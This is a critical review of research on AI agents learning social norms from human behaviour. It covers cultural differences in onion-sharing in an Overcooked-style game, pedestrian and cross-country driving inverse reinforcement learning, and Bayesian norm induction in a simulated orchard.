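The game is a simplified version of Overcooked. A chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen and have separate scores. The right chef has to walk much farther from the onions to the stove than the left chef does. The left chef can leave an onion for the right chef on a square between them, called the cooperation bridge, but this takes time that the left chef could have spent making soup.

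Each participant played three rounds of 60 seconds. A program controlled the other chef, although the participants didn't know this. In rounds 1 and 3 the participant had the easy kitchen on the left, and the program signaled for help with an exclamation mark on the bridge whenever its chef walked past empty-handed. In round 2 the two chefs swapped sides. The program's chef then left onions on the bridge for a random half of the participants, but kept every onion when playing with the rest.

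All the participants lived in the United States, and 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino players to share more, because earlier studies describe Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average. In round 1, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (SD 0.28) and White players shared 0.14 (SD 0.21). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (P < 0.001), but players differed much more within each group than between groups. By these figures, group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation between players. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain 8%.

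The groups also differed in gender, with men making up 48% of the Latino players and 22% of the White players. The researchers report that men shared "about 10% more" than women in round 1 and that this effect was twice the size of the cultural one. These statements seem incompatible, since Latino players shared about 70% more than White players. If men shared 0.2 more onions per soup than women, which is twice the cultural gap, the difference in gender makeup would account for about half of that gap. If men shared only 10% more, it would account for almost none of it. The cultural difference remained significant when the researchers controlled for gender, but they don't describe controlling for it in the data they gave to the learner.

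### From recordings to a reward

The learner used only round 1. The researchers cut the games into short recordings, each starting when a player picks up an onion and ending when the player puts it on the bridge or in their own pot. This gave 2,958 recordings, of which 476 ended at the bridge. They made one dataset from the Latino players' recordings and one from the White players'. For comparison, they made two more datasets, one in which every onion goes to the bridge and one in which none does.

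About 16% of the recorded onions went to the bridge. Based on the group averages, the share would be only 4% to 7%, at three onions per soup. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that pooling the data gives equal weight to each onion instead of each player, so a player who shared many onions and delivered no soup would raise the pooled share a lot but might not affect the average per soup at all.

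The reward depends on 18 numbers:

| Feature | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the agent is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove while carrying an onion | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether the agent is holding an onion | 1 |
| Whether the other chef is holding an onion | 1 |

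A small neural network turns these numbers into a reward. The method is maximum-entropy IRL with a network in place of a weighted sum. Instead of comparing feature counts, the program compares how often the players and an agent trained on the current reward visit each state:

∂L/∂r(s) = μ_players(s) − μ_agent(s).

Here L is the log-likelihood of the recordings, r(s) is the reward for state s, and each μ is an expected number of visits. If the players spent more time than the agent in states with an onion on the bridge, the program raises the reward for those states.

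The researchers chose the features by hand and adjusted them after seeing training results. Two of the features, the onion on the bridge and the onion in the other chef's hands, already single out sharing, so the learner only had to estimate how much sharing was worth. It could not have learned a rule such as "help when somebody asks", because no feature records the call for help, even though that call might well decide whether a norm applies.

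Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The Latino players' reward function assigned a higher value than the White players' to onions on the bridge and in the other chef's hands. The researchers trained one reward function on each dataset, so it is hard to tell how much these values would change with another sample of players or another training run.

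### What the sharing ratio measures

To compare the rewards, Oliveira and colleagues took trips that end at the bridge and trips that end at the player's own pot. They calculated

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking,

after rescaling the rewards to a common range. The reward learned from the recordings in which every onion went to the bridge had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino players' reward, the White players' reward and the reward learned from recordings without any sharing.

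The ratio doesn't measure how often an agent shares. Suppose cooking earns 0.5 per step under two reward functions, while sharing earns 0.3 under one and 0.4 under the other. The ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, but an agent that always takes the trip that earns more per step would never share in either case. The ratio also excludes everything that happens after the chef puts the onion down, including the delivery of the soup.

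Oliveira and colleagues treat 0 and 1 as the extremes of the ratio. They explain that even their two extreme agents don't reach these values because both kinds of trip have some features in common, such as holding an onion. By their formula, however, a ratio of 1 means that both trips are equally rewarding, so an agent that cares only about sharing should score above 1.

According to the University of Washington, the agent trained on Latino players gave away more onions than the other agent. The paper shows one example of each agent's behaviour and reports the rest as ratios, which are harder to interpret than a count of onions would have been. Readers therefore can't check whether the agents shared as often as the players they learned from.

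### Six new kitchens

The first transfer test changed the environment. The researchers moved the player, the onion store and the counters to make six new kitchens, and reused the old rewards without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the kitchens, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino players' reward had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

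Rewards should be most useful for this kind of change, since an onion on the bridge means the same thing wherever the bridge is. But the test was fairly easy, because the Latino players' reward gives extra value to an onion on the bridge, and every sharing trip in every kitchen ends with one there. The ratio for that reward was therefore likely to stay higher unless the values of the position features changed a lot between layouts.

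The researchers didn't record people playing in the new kitchens, so the agents' behavior there can't be compared with human behavior. When the bridge is far away, Latino players might share much less, or the gap between the groups might close. The missing recordings also affect the ratio, which in the original kitchen used sharing and cooking trips taken from human play. The researchers don't explain where the trips in the new kitchens came from. They could have invited some of the same players back to play in a kitchen where helping takes more effort, which would have tested whether the learned reward predicts what people do there.

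### From onions to money

The second test uses a different task. An agent and a poorer neighbour each have some money, and at every step the agent either keeps what it has or donates 1 unit. The agent starts with 5 units and the neighbour with 2. Each pays 1 unit per step, or 2 units with a probability of 20%. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the neighbour receives 2. On average, the agent earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it can barely cover its own costs. The neighbour earns 0.25 and spends 1.2.

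A reward for onions has nothing to say about money. The researchers connected the two tasks by hand:

1. They kept two of the features from the game, "other agent has onion" and "onions in pot", and dropped the rest.
2. They renamed the first "other agent has the resource" and the second "I have the resource".
3. They decided that an agent has the resource whenever its balance is above zero.
4. They gave the renamed features the values learned in the game.
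5. They added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, which they wrote themselves.

The resulting reward at each step is

R = [own balance > 0] + w · [neighbour's balance > 0] − [own balance = 0],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. The four agents differ only in w. A standard reinforcement-learning program then worked out when each agent should donate.

A rough calculation shows how the decision to donate depends on w. The neighbour spends at least 1 unit per step, so a donated unit keeps its balance above zero for about one step, which is worth w to the agent. If the donation later leaves the agent without money for one extra step, the agent misses the 1 point it would have earned for having the resource and incurs the penalty of 1, a total loss of 2. Donating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of that happening is below w/2.

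| Source of the reward | w | Donates if the chance of running out is below |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings without sharing | 0 | Never donates |
| White players | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Recordings with constant sharing | 1 | 50% |

The agent with the Latino players' values donated more often than the one with the White players' values. Both tended to donate when they had plenty and the neighbour had run out. This favours learning rewards over cloning behaviour, because a cloned policy for carrying onions has no action for giving money.

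The human data, though, contributed a single number per group. Once the researchers chose to map the other chef's onion to the neighbour's money, a larger number was bound to favour more donations. The order of the agents stayed the same in robustness checks that doubled the length of the task and changed the probabilities of the expenses, but these checks didn't vary the mapping or the penalty.

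Other mappings would have been just as natural. The closest counterpart to "other agent has onion" is "agent has onion", which was also among the 18 numbers, but the researchers used "onions in pot" for the agent's own resource. If the learned value of holding an onion was much lower than the value of having onions in the pot, this choice made both groups' agents less generous, because it gave them more to lose by running out of money. The researchers could also have translated "onion on bridge" as "I have just donated". This would reward the act of giving, so an agent might keep donating to a neighbour who already had plenty. We can't tell from the recordings which translation captures what the players cared about.

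The values are also uncertain. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so "other agent has onion" has no single weight. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers extracted or scaled the value for each feature, yet an agent would donate a different amount if w were, say, 0.5 instead of 0.27.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that using hand-made features for the mapping can introduce bias, and they leave learning general features from many tasks to future work. They also note that nobody has yet tested whether Latino and White participants differ in the donation task, and that the AI would be culturally misaligned if the participants' behaviour didn't match the predictions.

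Two studies give some reason to expect a mismatch. Gurven and Winking's *Collective Action in Action* found no robust correlation between how much Tsimane villagers in lowland Bolivia gave in several economic games and how much they shared food, took part in communal work and contributed to a feast. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men played an investment game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local form of gift-giving. If a new description of the same game can change how people play it, a number learned from how people handle onions in the cooking game may not predict how they treat money.

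### One minute of help

Participants whom the program had helped in round 2 at least doubled their sharing in round 3, while the others shared about as much as before (P = 0.44 for the change). Because the program's behaviour in round 2 was chosen at random, its help must have caused most of the difference. Everyone had spent a minute in the worse kitchen, so sympathy with the chef on the right can't alone explain the difference.

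The players' average in round 1 was about 0.18 onions per soup. Doubling it adds another 0.18, nearly twice the gap between the cultural groups. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant in round 1 but not in round 3.

An agent that learned its reward in round 1 and joined the game in round 3 would share at the old rate with players who had become much more generous. Retraining on round 3 would update the average but mix players the program had helped with players it had ignored. To learn how the two groups differ, the agent needs a feature that records whether somebody has recently helped the player. None of the 18 numbers does that, and since nobody had received help before round 1, the recordings from that round could not have shown how useful such a feature would be.

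It is unclear whether the norm changed or only the context. The players may have followed a norm of returning favours all along, and round 2 only put them in a new context. They may have concluded from the program's behaviour that sharing was normal in this game, which is closer to a changed norm. Some may simply have learned how useful the bridge was. These explanations predict different behaviour with a new partner, but the study stopped after round 3.

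### Group averages as demonstrators

Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent on each group as a whole, so each agent imitates an average player who may not exist. For example, the reported means and standard deviations would be exactly the same if 42% of the Latino players shared 0.57 onions per soup, 31% of the White players shared 0.46, and everyone else shared nothing. Most players in both groups would then never share, and the groups would differ mainly in the size of the minority that shared fairly often. An agent that shared at the average rate would behave like neither kind of player. Learning a separate reward for each player would distinguish the two kinds, but each participant supplied only about ten short recordings.

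The average behaviour of a group also isn't a norm, and nobody asked the participants whether the chef on the left ought to share. Latino players may recognise a duty to help that many of them neglected in a hurry, or they may regard helping as kind but optional. If they recognise a duty, the agent should share more than its demonstrators did; if they consider helping optional, it may share or not as its owner prefers. The study measured only behaviour, as Oliveira and colleagues note, and not what participants believed or intended.

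The stakes were also low. Participants were paid $2 for about ten minutes whatever their score, so giving away an onion meant losing a few seconds and some points they couldn't spend. Oliveira and colleagues suspect this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and suggest paying players for each soup. They also warn that the game offered one clear way to be kind, whereas real decisions about helping often have no obviously right answer.

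Even with higher stakes, it would be hard to tell why a player shares. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem with a model in which each player's reward combines their own interests with their partner's. For two players,

R₁ = r₁ + λ₁ r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are what each player wants for themselves and λ₁ is the first player's altruism. A selfish player has a λ of zero and a spiteful one has a negative λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing one fixed group of players leaves these quantities ambiguous, much as observing one environment leaves an ordinary reward ambiguous. Observing each player in two sufficiently different groups identifies λ exactly and the players' own rewards up to a constant, provided that the players are optimal apart from noise and know what their partners want.

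The researchers tested their method in a simulated kitchen with three programmed chefs, all slightly spiteful, who worked two at a time. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, using data from all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in estimates of the chefs' altruism from 0.076 to 0.008, and of their own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. The researchers then used the learned rewards to build partners with any chosen level of altruism. An older method trained on only one pair produced "altruistic" partners that didn't help the other chef and sometimes did harm.

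In Oliveira and colleagues' first round, every participant faced the same programmed partner, who always had the worse kitchen and called for help. A player might pass onions because they want the other chef to do well, because they enjoy using the bridge, or because they want the exclamation marks to stop. Players with these different motives would act differently beside a chef who had plenty of onions, but the recordings include no such partner. Adding one would be easy, since the partner is a program.

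Other researchers have criticised the wider practice of inferring a culture's values from behaviour, though their work concerns language models. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They found that estimates of a community's values shift when the sample leaves out some subgroups, which is a concern for the cooking experiment's White sample, as it was 78% female. They also found that people can give similar answers while ranking the underlying values differently, and concluded that researchers should ask people about their priorities directly.

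*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which tests how well language models predict survey answers by country, warns that a forecast that is accurate on average for a country should not be used to stereotype the people who live there. In the cooking game, an agent would learn very little about how much a player shares from knowing the player's group, so an agent that adjusted its manners to a customer's apparent ethnicity would often be wrong as well as insulting.

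Oliveira and colleagues note that an agent could learn prejudice and discrimination from a community just as it learns generosity, and they propose filters on what it learns and does. Someone outside the learning process would have to decide what those filters block. In the cooking game, a simpler improvement would be to ask each player how many onions the chef on the left ought to share. If the players' answers agreed more closely than their behaviour did, the agent would have a norm to learn.

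## Recorded behaviour: pedestrians and drivers as demonstrators

Unlike the players in the cooking game, who knew they were taking part in a study, people who cross a campus or drive home mostly don't think about who might learn from them. Cameras can record thousands of them cheaply. Like the physicians whose treatment records served as demonstrations, these pedestrians and drivers aren't teaching a robot, so they have no reason to exaggerate their actions for it. They also follow many unwritten rules, such as how much room to leave a stranger. But a recording doesn't contain their reasons, and nobody has checked that they were behaving well.

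### Learning from campus footage

Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used overhead video of pedestrians. The video supplies positions but no actions or goals, so they assumed each person was heading for the place where their recorded path ended. In the simulation, they replaced one pedestrian with the robot and replayed everyone else's recorded movements. They fitted the reward by maximum-entropy IRL, using features that described the risk of colliding with people nearby and the direction of the goal.

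The robot learned from one recording of a university campus and was then tested on another campus recording and on a quieter pavement. In both tests, it came within 1.2 metres of other people less often than the pedestrians it replaced. It also reached its goal without a collision more often than a robot trained with an older deep IRL method. Moving from the campus to the pavement was a real change of place and crowd density, which few of the simulated experiments on norms included.

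The replayed pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, however. If it cut in front of somebody, that person kept walking along the recorded path. The experiment therefore shows that the robot could fit into gaps in human traffic, but not how people would respond to it.

Earlier robots had also used IRL among people. According to Baghi and Dudek, Henry and colleagues (2010) learned rewards for planning paths through crowds, and Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) built on work that had tested a real robot in an overtaking manoeuvre. Okal and Arras also used a real robot, and Kim and Pineau used a learned reward on a robotic wheelchair. Many of these systems relied on hand-chosen features.

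### Giving way at a doorway

A newer method learns directly from images. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated robot to pass through a narrow doorway while a person came the other way. The demonstrators were human experts who set out to teach the robot, working in a photorealistic simulator. They gave 15 demonstrations from seven combinations of starting points and goals.

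The robot represents the 6-by-6-metre area around the door as a grid of 60 by 60 squares. Its neural network receives eight images of this grid: three colour channels of a view from above, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The network outputs a reward for every square. The program trains the network by comparing visits to squares, as in the cooking game, but looks only ten steps ahead.

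Fifteen demonstrations leave most of the floor unvisited, so the researchers made extra training paths by moving the start of each demonstration to six random positions nearby. They also marked where the expert had stopped for at least three seconds, because otherwise a planner that looks ten squares ahead would always seem to be moving.

The extra paths left the reward map full of small bumps where the robot could get stuck. To remove them, Kathuria and colleagues added a penalty for differences between neighbouring squares. For two squares whose rewards differ by d, it is proportional to

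d² · exp(−d² / 2σ²),

and squares that are farther apart count for less. If σ is 1, a difference of 1 costs 0.61 and a difference of 3 costs only 0.10. The penalty therefore flattens small bumps but tolerates a sharp drop, such as the one between the floor and a wall. The researchers call the result smooth maximum-entropy deep IRL, or S-MEDIRL.

In use, the robot computes a new reward map and path every 0.2 seconds. The learned reward determines where the robot should wait and when it should go. ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance program, then steers it along the path and keeps it from hitting the person.

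The researchers tested 13 new combinations of starting points and goals, with five runs of each. ORCA with a shortest-path planner got stuck face to face with the person in all but three. Adding a hand-written rule that sent the robot back to its starting position after ten seconds of deadlock raised the success rate to about 82% of runs, the same as deep IRL without the smoothing penalty. S-MEDIRL succeeded in about 92%. Where somebody had to give way, the person took roughly 20 seconds longer with the hand-written rule than with S-MEDIRL, and the robot took roughly 30 seconds longer.

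A difference of 10 percentage points over 65 runs is only about seven runs. It also comes mostly from getting stuck less often, since both IRL robots had learned to wait for the person.

All the tests used the same doorway and one simulated person who never stepped back. The starting points and goals varied, but no test used a new building or a crowd. Because the person never gave way, the robot had to yield to succeed. If the person had been willing to step back, a robot that pushed through the door would have arrived sooner and counted as a success. Kathuria and colleagues note that their method depends on good demonstrations and that "good" is hard to quantify.

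### German weights in Chinese traffic

Driving offers much larger changes of place. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on highway recordings from Germany and tested it on recordings from China and the United States. They split the value of each action into two parts:

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w.

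Ψ is a neural network with 12 outputs that is meant to capture what all drivers have in common. The 12 weights in w represent the local driving culture. The program learns Ψ from the German data with every weight in w set to 1. For a new country, it keeps Ψ and refits only w, using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data.

One test used time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. The table shows the error relative to local drivers in 100 randomly chosen cases.

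| Model | Error in China | Error in the USA |
|---|---|---|
| German weights, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model with refitted weights | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Local neural network, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Local neural network, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

Refitting clearly helped, but the local network is a weak baseline because it did worse with 30% of the local data than a German model trained without any. It would have been fairer to train the same network on German data and then adjust it with the same small local sample. That would show whether the gain came from IRL or just from starting with German data.

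It is also unclear how much of the difference between countries is cultural. The German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second and the Chinese and American ones at 0 to 25. The slowest third of the Chinese drivers averaged 2.3 metres per second, a speed typical of a traffic jam in any country. With its German weights unchanged, the model averaged 2.2 metres per second for this group, so it reproduced their low speed from the traffic conditions alone.

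The refitted weights may therefore reflect dense traffic rather than Chinese social norms. Refitting them to data from a German traffic jam would help separate the two. If the result resembled the Chinese weights, congestion would explain most of the difference attributed to culture.

Keeping Ψ fixed is also a problem because Ψ, unlike a reward, already includes the expected consequences of each action, as learned on German roads. Pulling into a gap has different consequences in a jam, and new weights can't fully correct for that.

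A study that did not use IRL also suggests that local driving depends heavily on the roads. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned a driving policy from recordings in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its destination 42% of the time. They then trained copies of the policy together on Singapore's map, with a reward of 1 for arriving, −0.75 for crashing or leaving the road, and a penalty for deviating too far from the Boston policy. The success rate rose above 90%.

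The cars also drove more like Singapore's drivers, even though they had no demonstrations from them, and their realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Part of that increase may reflect safer driving, because the score includes collisions and departures from the road. Still, a claim that a learned reward has picked up local norms should be tested against a car that has only practised on the local map.

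### Drivers who break the rules

Lu and colleagues define driving culture as an informal pattern that drivers share, which sometimes conflicts with traffic regulations. A car that matches local drivers perfectly will also match their violations. If hardly anybody stops fully at stop signs, as Tesla found among its customers, a car that stops fully will look less local. Lu and colleagues list obedience to regulations as one part of driving culture, but they report no measure of it.

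Removing bad examples works only if they can be recognised. Baghi and Dudek deleted pedestrian paths that contained collisions, which a computer can detect from positions. A program that deleted every case of queue-jumping would have to identify who was in the queue, so it would already need to contain much of the norm it was supposed to learn.

Risk scores have the same limitation. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which fits driving rewards by maximum-entropy IRL, grades behaviour by time to collision and by the gap in seconds to the car ahead. These grades could identify tailgaters, but a driver who lets somebody merge also has a short gap for a moment and might get a worse grade for being polite.

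*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines what happens when the demonstrators want different things. Koev trained programmed drivers to be egoistic, prosocial or altruistic and mixed their recordings in equal parts. The learning program, IQ-Learn, estimates the value of each action and works out the reward from those values. In a small grid test, the car trained on this mix stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when the road was clear.

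Koev's remedy is to have the designer choose an angle α and pull the learned reward towards

cos α · (own progress) + sin α · (effect on others).

An angle of 0° counts only the car's own interests, 45° balances them with the interests of others, and 90° counts only the interests of others. The second part adds points for slowing down when others approach the junction and subtracts them for forcing others to brake. The table shows results from a more realistic simulated junction. All the learners had the same mixed recordings.

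| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Learner without a target | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Learner at 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Learner at 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Learner at 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

Changing the angle changes the car's behaviour a great deal, so the recordings alone did not determine how the car should behave toward others. Koev sees it as an advantage that designers and regulators can inspect the choice of angle. But because the designer makes that choice, the norm comes from the designer, not the demonstrators. The thesis acknowledges that both parts of the formula are still written by hand.

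Koev also presents the 45° learner's collision rate, which is slightly below the prosocial expert's, as evidence that the learner combined the driving skills of all three groups. But the difference is within the variation between runs, and the learner ran out of time more often. Among trips that ended in a collision or an arrival, the expert collided in 32% and the learner in 33%. The 90° learner collided in 92% of such trips, but its overall collision rate is the lowest in the table because it seldom made much progress.

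These drivers also differ from bad drivers in real recordings. Each acted consistently on a known reward, and none was trying to cause harm. Koev planned to add a minority of hostile demonstrations to a mostly safe set but ran out of time.

### What the scores measure

A collision is nearly always a failure, but avoiding collisions is weak evidence that a robot follows social norms. The distance it keeps from people is closer to a social norm, but measuring it can also mislead. Baghi and Dudek add one to the count for every person within range at every time step, so a robot that stops beside a door to let someone out may score worse than one that brushes past quickly.

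Baghi and Dudek suggest that their robot intruded less than real people partly because friends walk close together, while the robot walked alone. If so, the count for people mixes two norms, one for friends and one for strangers, and only the norm for strangers applies to a robot. Counting only encounters between strangers would give a better standard.

Distance scores can also look good without any social learning. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replays pedestrians from walking-tour videos but uses a hand-written reward, which encourages progress, penalises collisions and awkward movements, and contains nothing about personal space. In videos from cities absent from training, the robot reached its goal without a collision 92.6% of the time. Trips typically lasted about 12 seconds, and the robot spent only 0.24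 seconds of each within 1.2 metres of somebody. The streets were fairly quiet, averaging 2.3 pedestrians in view, so avoiding collisions was nearly enough to keep a polite distance.

The same policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a physical robot. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%. A success rate also doesn't show whether the robot passed between two people who were talking.

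Asking people which path they would take gets closer to the norm than recording how they move. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) showed 54 participants scenes with three or four possible paths and asked them to choose the one they would take while respecting social norms. Their choices varied, so a robot that differs from one recorded pedestrian may still be behaving acceptably. The study also asked a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to choose. In most scenes, its top two choices matched the paths that people favoured. This is a modest result, because two random guesses among three or four paths would include the most popular one at least half the time.

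Kathuria and colleagues' record of how long the other person took is useful because it measures how much the robot's behaviour delayed somebody else. The ratings of the physical robot waiter covered how enjoyable and sociable it was, not whether it followed a norm. In a field trial, researchers could record delays to passers-by and ask them whether the robot had behaved properly. They should also ask about human pedestrians on the same route, since they don't always behave properly either.

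## Experiments with agents that go on learning norms from others

Suppose a club's waiters have always kept clear of idle guests, and a robot waiter has learned this norm from recordings of them. Then a new manager takes over, and within a few weeks the staff walk straight past idle guests and nobody minds. The recordings are now out of date, and better inference cannot correct that. Norms can also shift quickly. The players in the cooking game at least doubled their sharing after one minute of help.

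To keep up with changing norms, the robot has to keep watching people while it works. When they stop behaving as it expects, it has to decide whether they are following a new norm or breaking the old one, and then whether to change its own behaviour.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) found support for the idea that people treat norms as constraints shared by everyone, unlike preferences, which vary from person to person. For example, people seem to reason roughly that a waiter who walks past ten idle guests is probably careless, but that if ten waiters each walk past one, the norm has probably lapsed. Seeing a violation also made participants think it less likely that the norm existed.

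Everyone's behaviour can change without the norm changing. If the manager has halved the staff, rushed waiters may cut past guests while still believing they should go around. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that researchers who study norms among language-model agents should measure what the agents expect of one another as well as what they do.

### Learning rules in an orchard

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that keep updating their beliefs about norms. The agents live in a simulated orchard and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby or when the river is dirty, so everyone loses if the agents strip the trees or nobody cleans the river. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

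The learner considers 68 possible norms, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. One prohibition forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. One obligation requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty. The list also includes pointless rules, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

The learner starts by giving each norm a probability of 5%. At every step, it uses the noisy-expert formula to calculate how likely the other agents' actions would be if that norm were the only one in force, and then applies Bayes' rule:

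P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) · P(norm).

When an agent walks around a neighbour's apple that it could have eaten, the learner assigns a higher probability to a ban on taking such apples. Once a norm's probability reaches 95%, the learner obeys it. The learner assumes that the others already know the norms and mostly comply, so it does not need to work out what each of them believes.

In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed two prohibitions and three obligations. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of these norms on average. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents need to learn norms by trial and error.

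However, only 32% of the norms the newcomer had learned were real. By these averages, it was obeying about 13 norms, about four of them real. The share of real norms had been 47% after the first 75 steps, so further watching added false norms faster than true ones.

Some of the false norms were harmless. A cleaner who cleans the river at 30% dirt also satisfies an obligation to clean it at 40%, but the program updates each norm separately, so it can't detect that the second is redundant. Other false norms came from coincidence: the river rarely became very dirty because the agents kept cleaning it, and the newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when it is more than 55% dirty. If the cleaning stopped, a newcomer with this belief would stand still when somebody needed to go to the river.

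The newcomer could also miss a real norm. Farmers were obliged to pay a cleaner, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this obligation a probability of only about 40%, because it took the failures as evidence against the norm.

### Why confidence slows the update

The waiter example from the introduction shows how a change in a norm affects this kind of learner. As before, each detour around an idle guest multiplies the odds for the norm by about 3.3, and each direct walk multiplies them by about 0.16.

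A newcomer robot that starts at 5% reaches 95% after seeing only five detours in a row. If the norm then lapses, how long the robot takes to recognise the change depends on how long it had been watching before.

| Trips watched under the old norm | Trips needed afterwards to bring the norm down to 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 5 |
| 30 | About 22 |
| 100 | About 79 |

After 100 trips, the robot's odds for the norm are more than 10³⁴ to 1. They are so high because the calculation assumes the norm never changes, so a trip from last year counts as much as one from this morning.

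A robot could instead assume a small chance that the norm changes before each trip. If that chance is 1%, its confidence before a trip can never exceed 99%, however long it has been watching. Three direct walks in a row would then lower its confidence to 27%. False alarms would be rare, because compliant waiters walk directly past on 12% of trips and so produce three direct walks in a row only about once in 600 sets of three trips. If the robot assumed a 10% chance of change, two direct walks would lower its confidence to 18%, but false alarms would be more common, because compliant waiters produce two in a row about once in 70 pairs of trips. The right setting depends on how often norms change, which the robot may have had little chance to observe.

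Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents don't allow for the possibility that norms change. In the main test, the experienced agents even start by assigning a probability of 1 to each of their norms, which Bayes' rule can never lower. The researchers tested whether norms survive when newcomers gradually replace the agents who knew them, but they didn't test a deliberate change of norm.

In this experiment, six agents each lived for a fixed number of steps, and when one died, a newcomer with low confidence in every norm replaced it. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Newcomers in the main test had learned most of these obligations within 300 steps. One reason the obligations died out was that they applied to particular roles, so a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from.

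The way agents acted on their beliefs is another likely reason they lost their obligations. Every ten steps, they drew a new set of norms to obey, choosing each norm with a probability equal to their confidence in it. An agent dropped an obligation, such as cleaning the river, halfway through if the next draw left it out. If a job takes two draws, an agent with 90% confidence finishes it 81% of the time, while one with 50% confidence finishes it only 25% of the time. Behaviour therefore declines faster than belief, and the next generation learns only from behaviour.

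### Evidence from sanctions

The agents in the orchard never punished one another, but people do. Sanctions such as a frown, a complaint or a refusal to cooperate provide evidence that is missing from demonstrations. If somebody walks through the baby's room and the family objects, the robot learns that there is probably a rule against doing so, even though no expert was ever tempted to break it.

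Sanctions also help distinguish a new norm from a violation. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines normative behaviour by a conventional pattern of sanctioning, and holds that only collective action can change a norm. On this view, if colleagues frown at a waiter who walks straight past, the norm about idle guests still stands. If they don't disapprove, it has lapsed, and if they frown at waiters who waste time on detours, a new norm has replaced it.

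The absence of a sanction is weaker evidence against a norm than a sanction is for it. Suppose people object to 30% of violations when a norm holds, and to 2% of the same actions when there is no norm. One objection multiplies the odds that the norm holds by 15, while one silence multiplies them by about 0.71. A robot that is 97% confident in the norm would need to observe ten silences to reach roughly even odds.

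The simulated agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) share a public record of every opportunity one of them had to zap another with a punishing beam. The record shows what the agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict what the group disapproves of, and has a built-in motive to punish the same things. In two games that tempted agents to leave the work to others, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more. The researchers suggest that cars could share a similar record of honks and use it to adapt to local driving customs.

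Sanctions can be hard to recognise. Drivers honk to warn one another of danger as well as to punish, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge. It can also be hard to tell which part of someone's behaviour provoked a sanction, and the better people comply, the fewer sanctions there are to learn from. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) therefore goes back to learning from agents who comply, with an extension that tolerates occasional violations.

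The main drawback of sanctions is that they come after the violation. A robot that learns from being sanctioned has already, for example, walked in on somebody or served wine to a child. It can learn a norm without breaking it by watching others get sanctioned, but only if they break that norm.

Asking people about norms can also help, provided the robot asks before it acts. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on a university campus. At each one, Pepper filmed its surroundings to recognise the type of room, then asked a person up to three questions about what it was allowed to do there. Pepper had already filmed the bathroom for 20 seconds when it learned that it was not allowed to capture images there.

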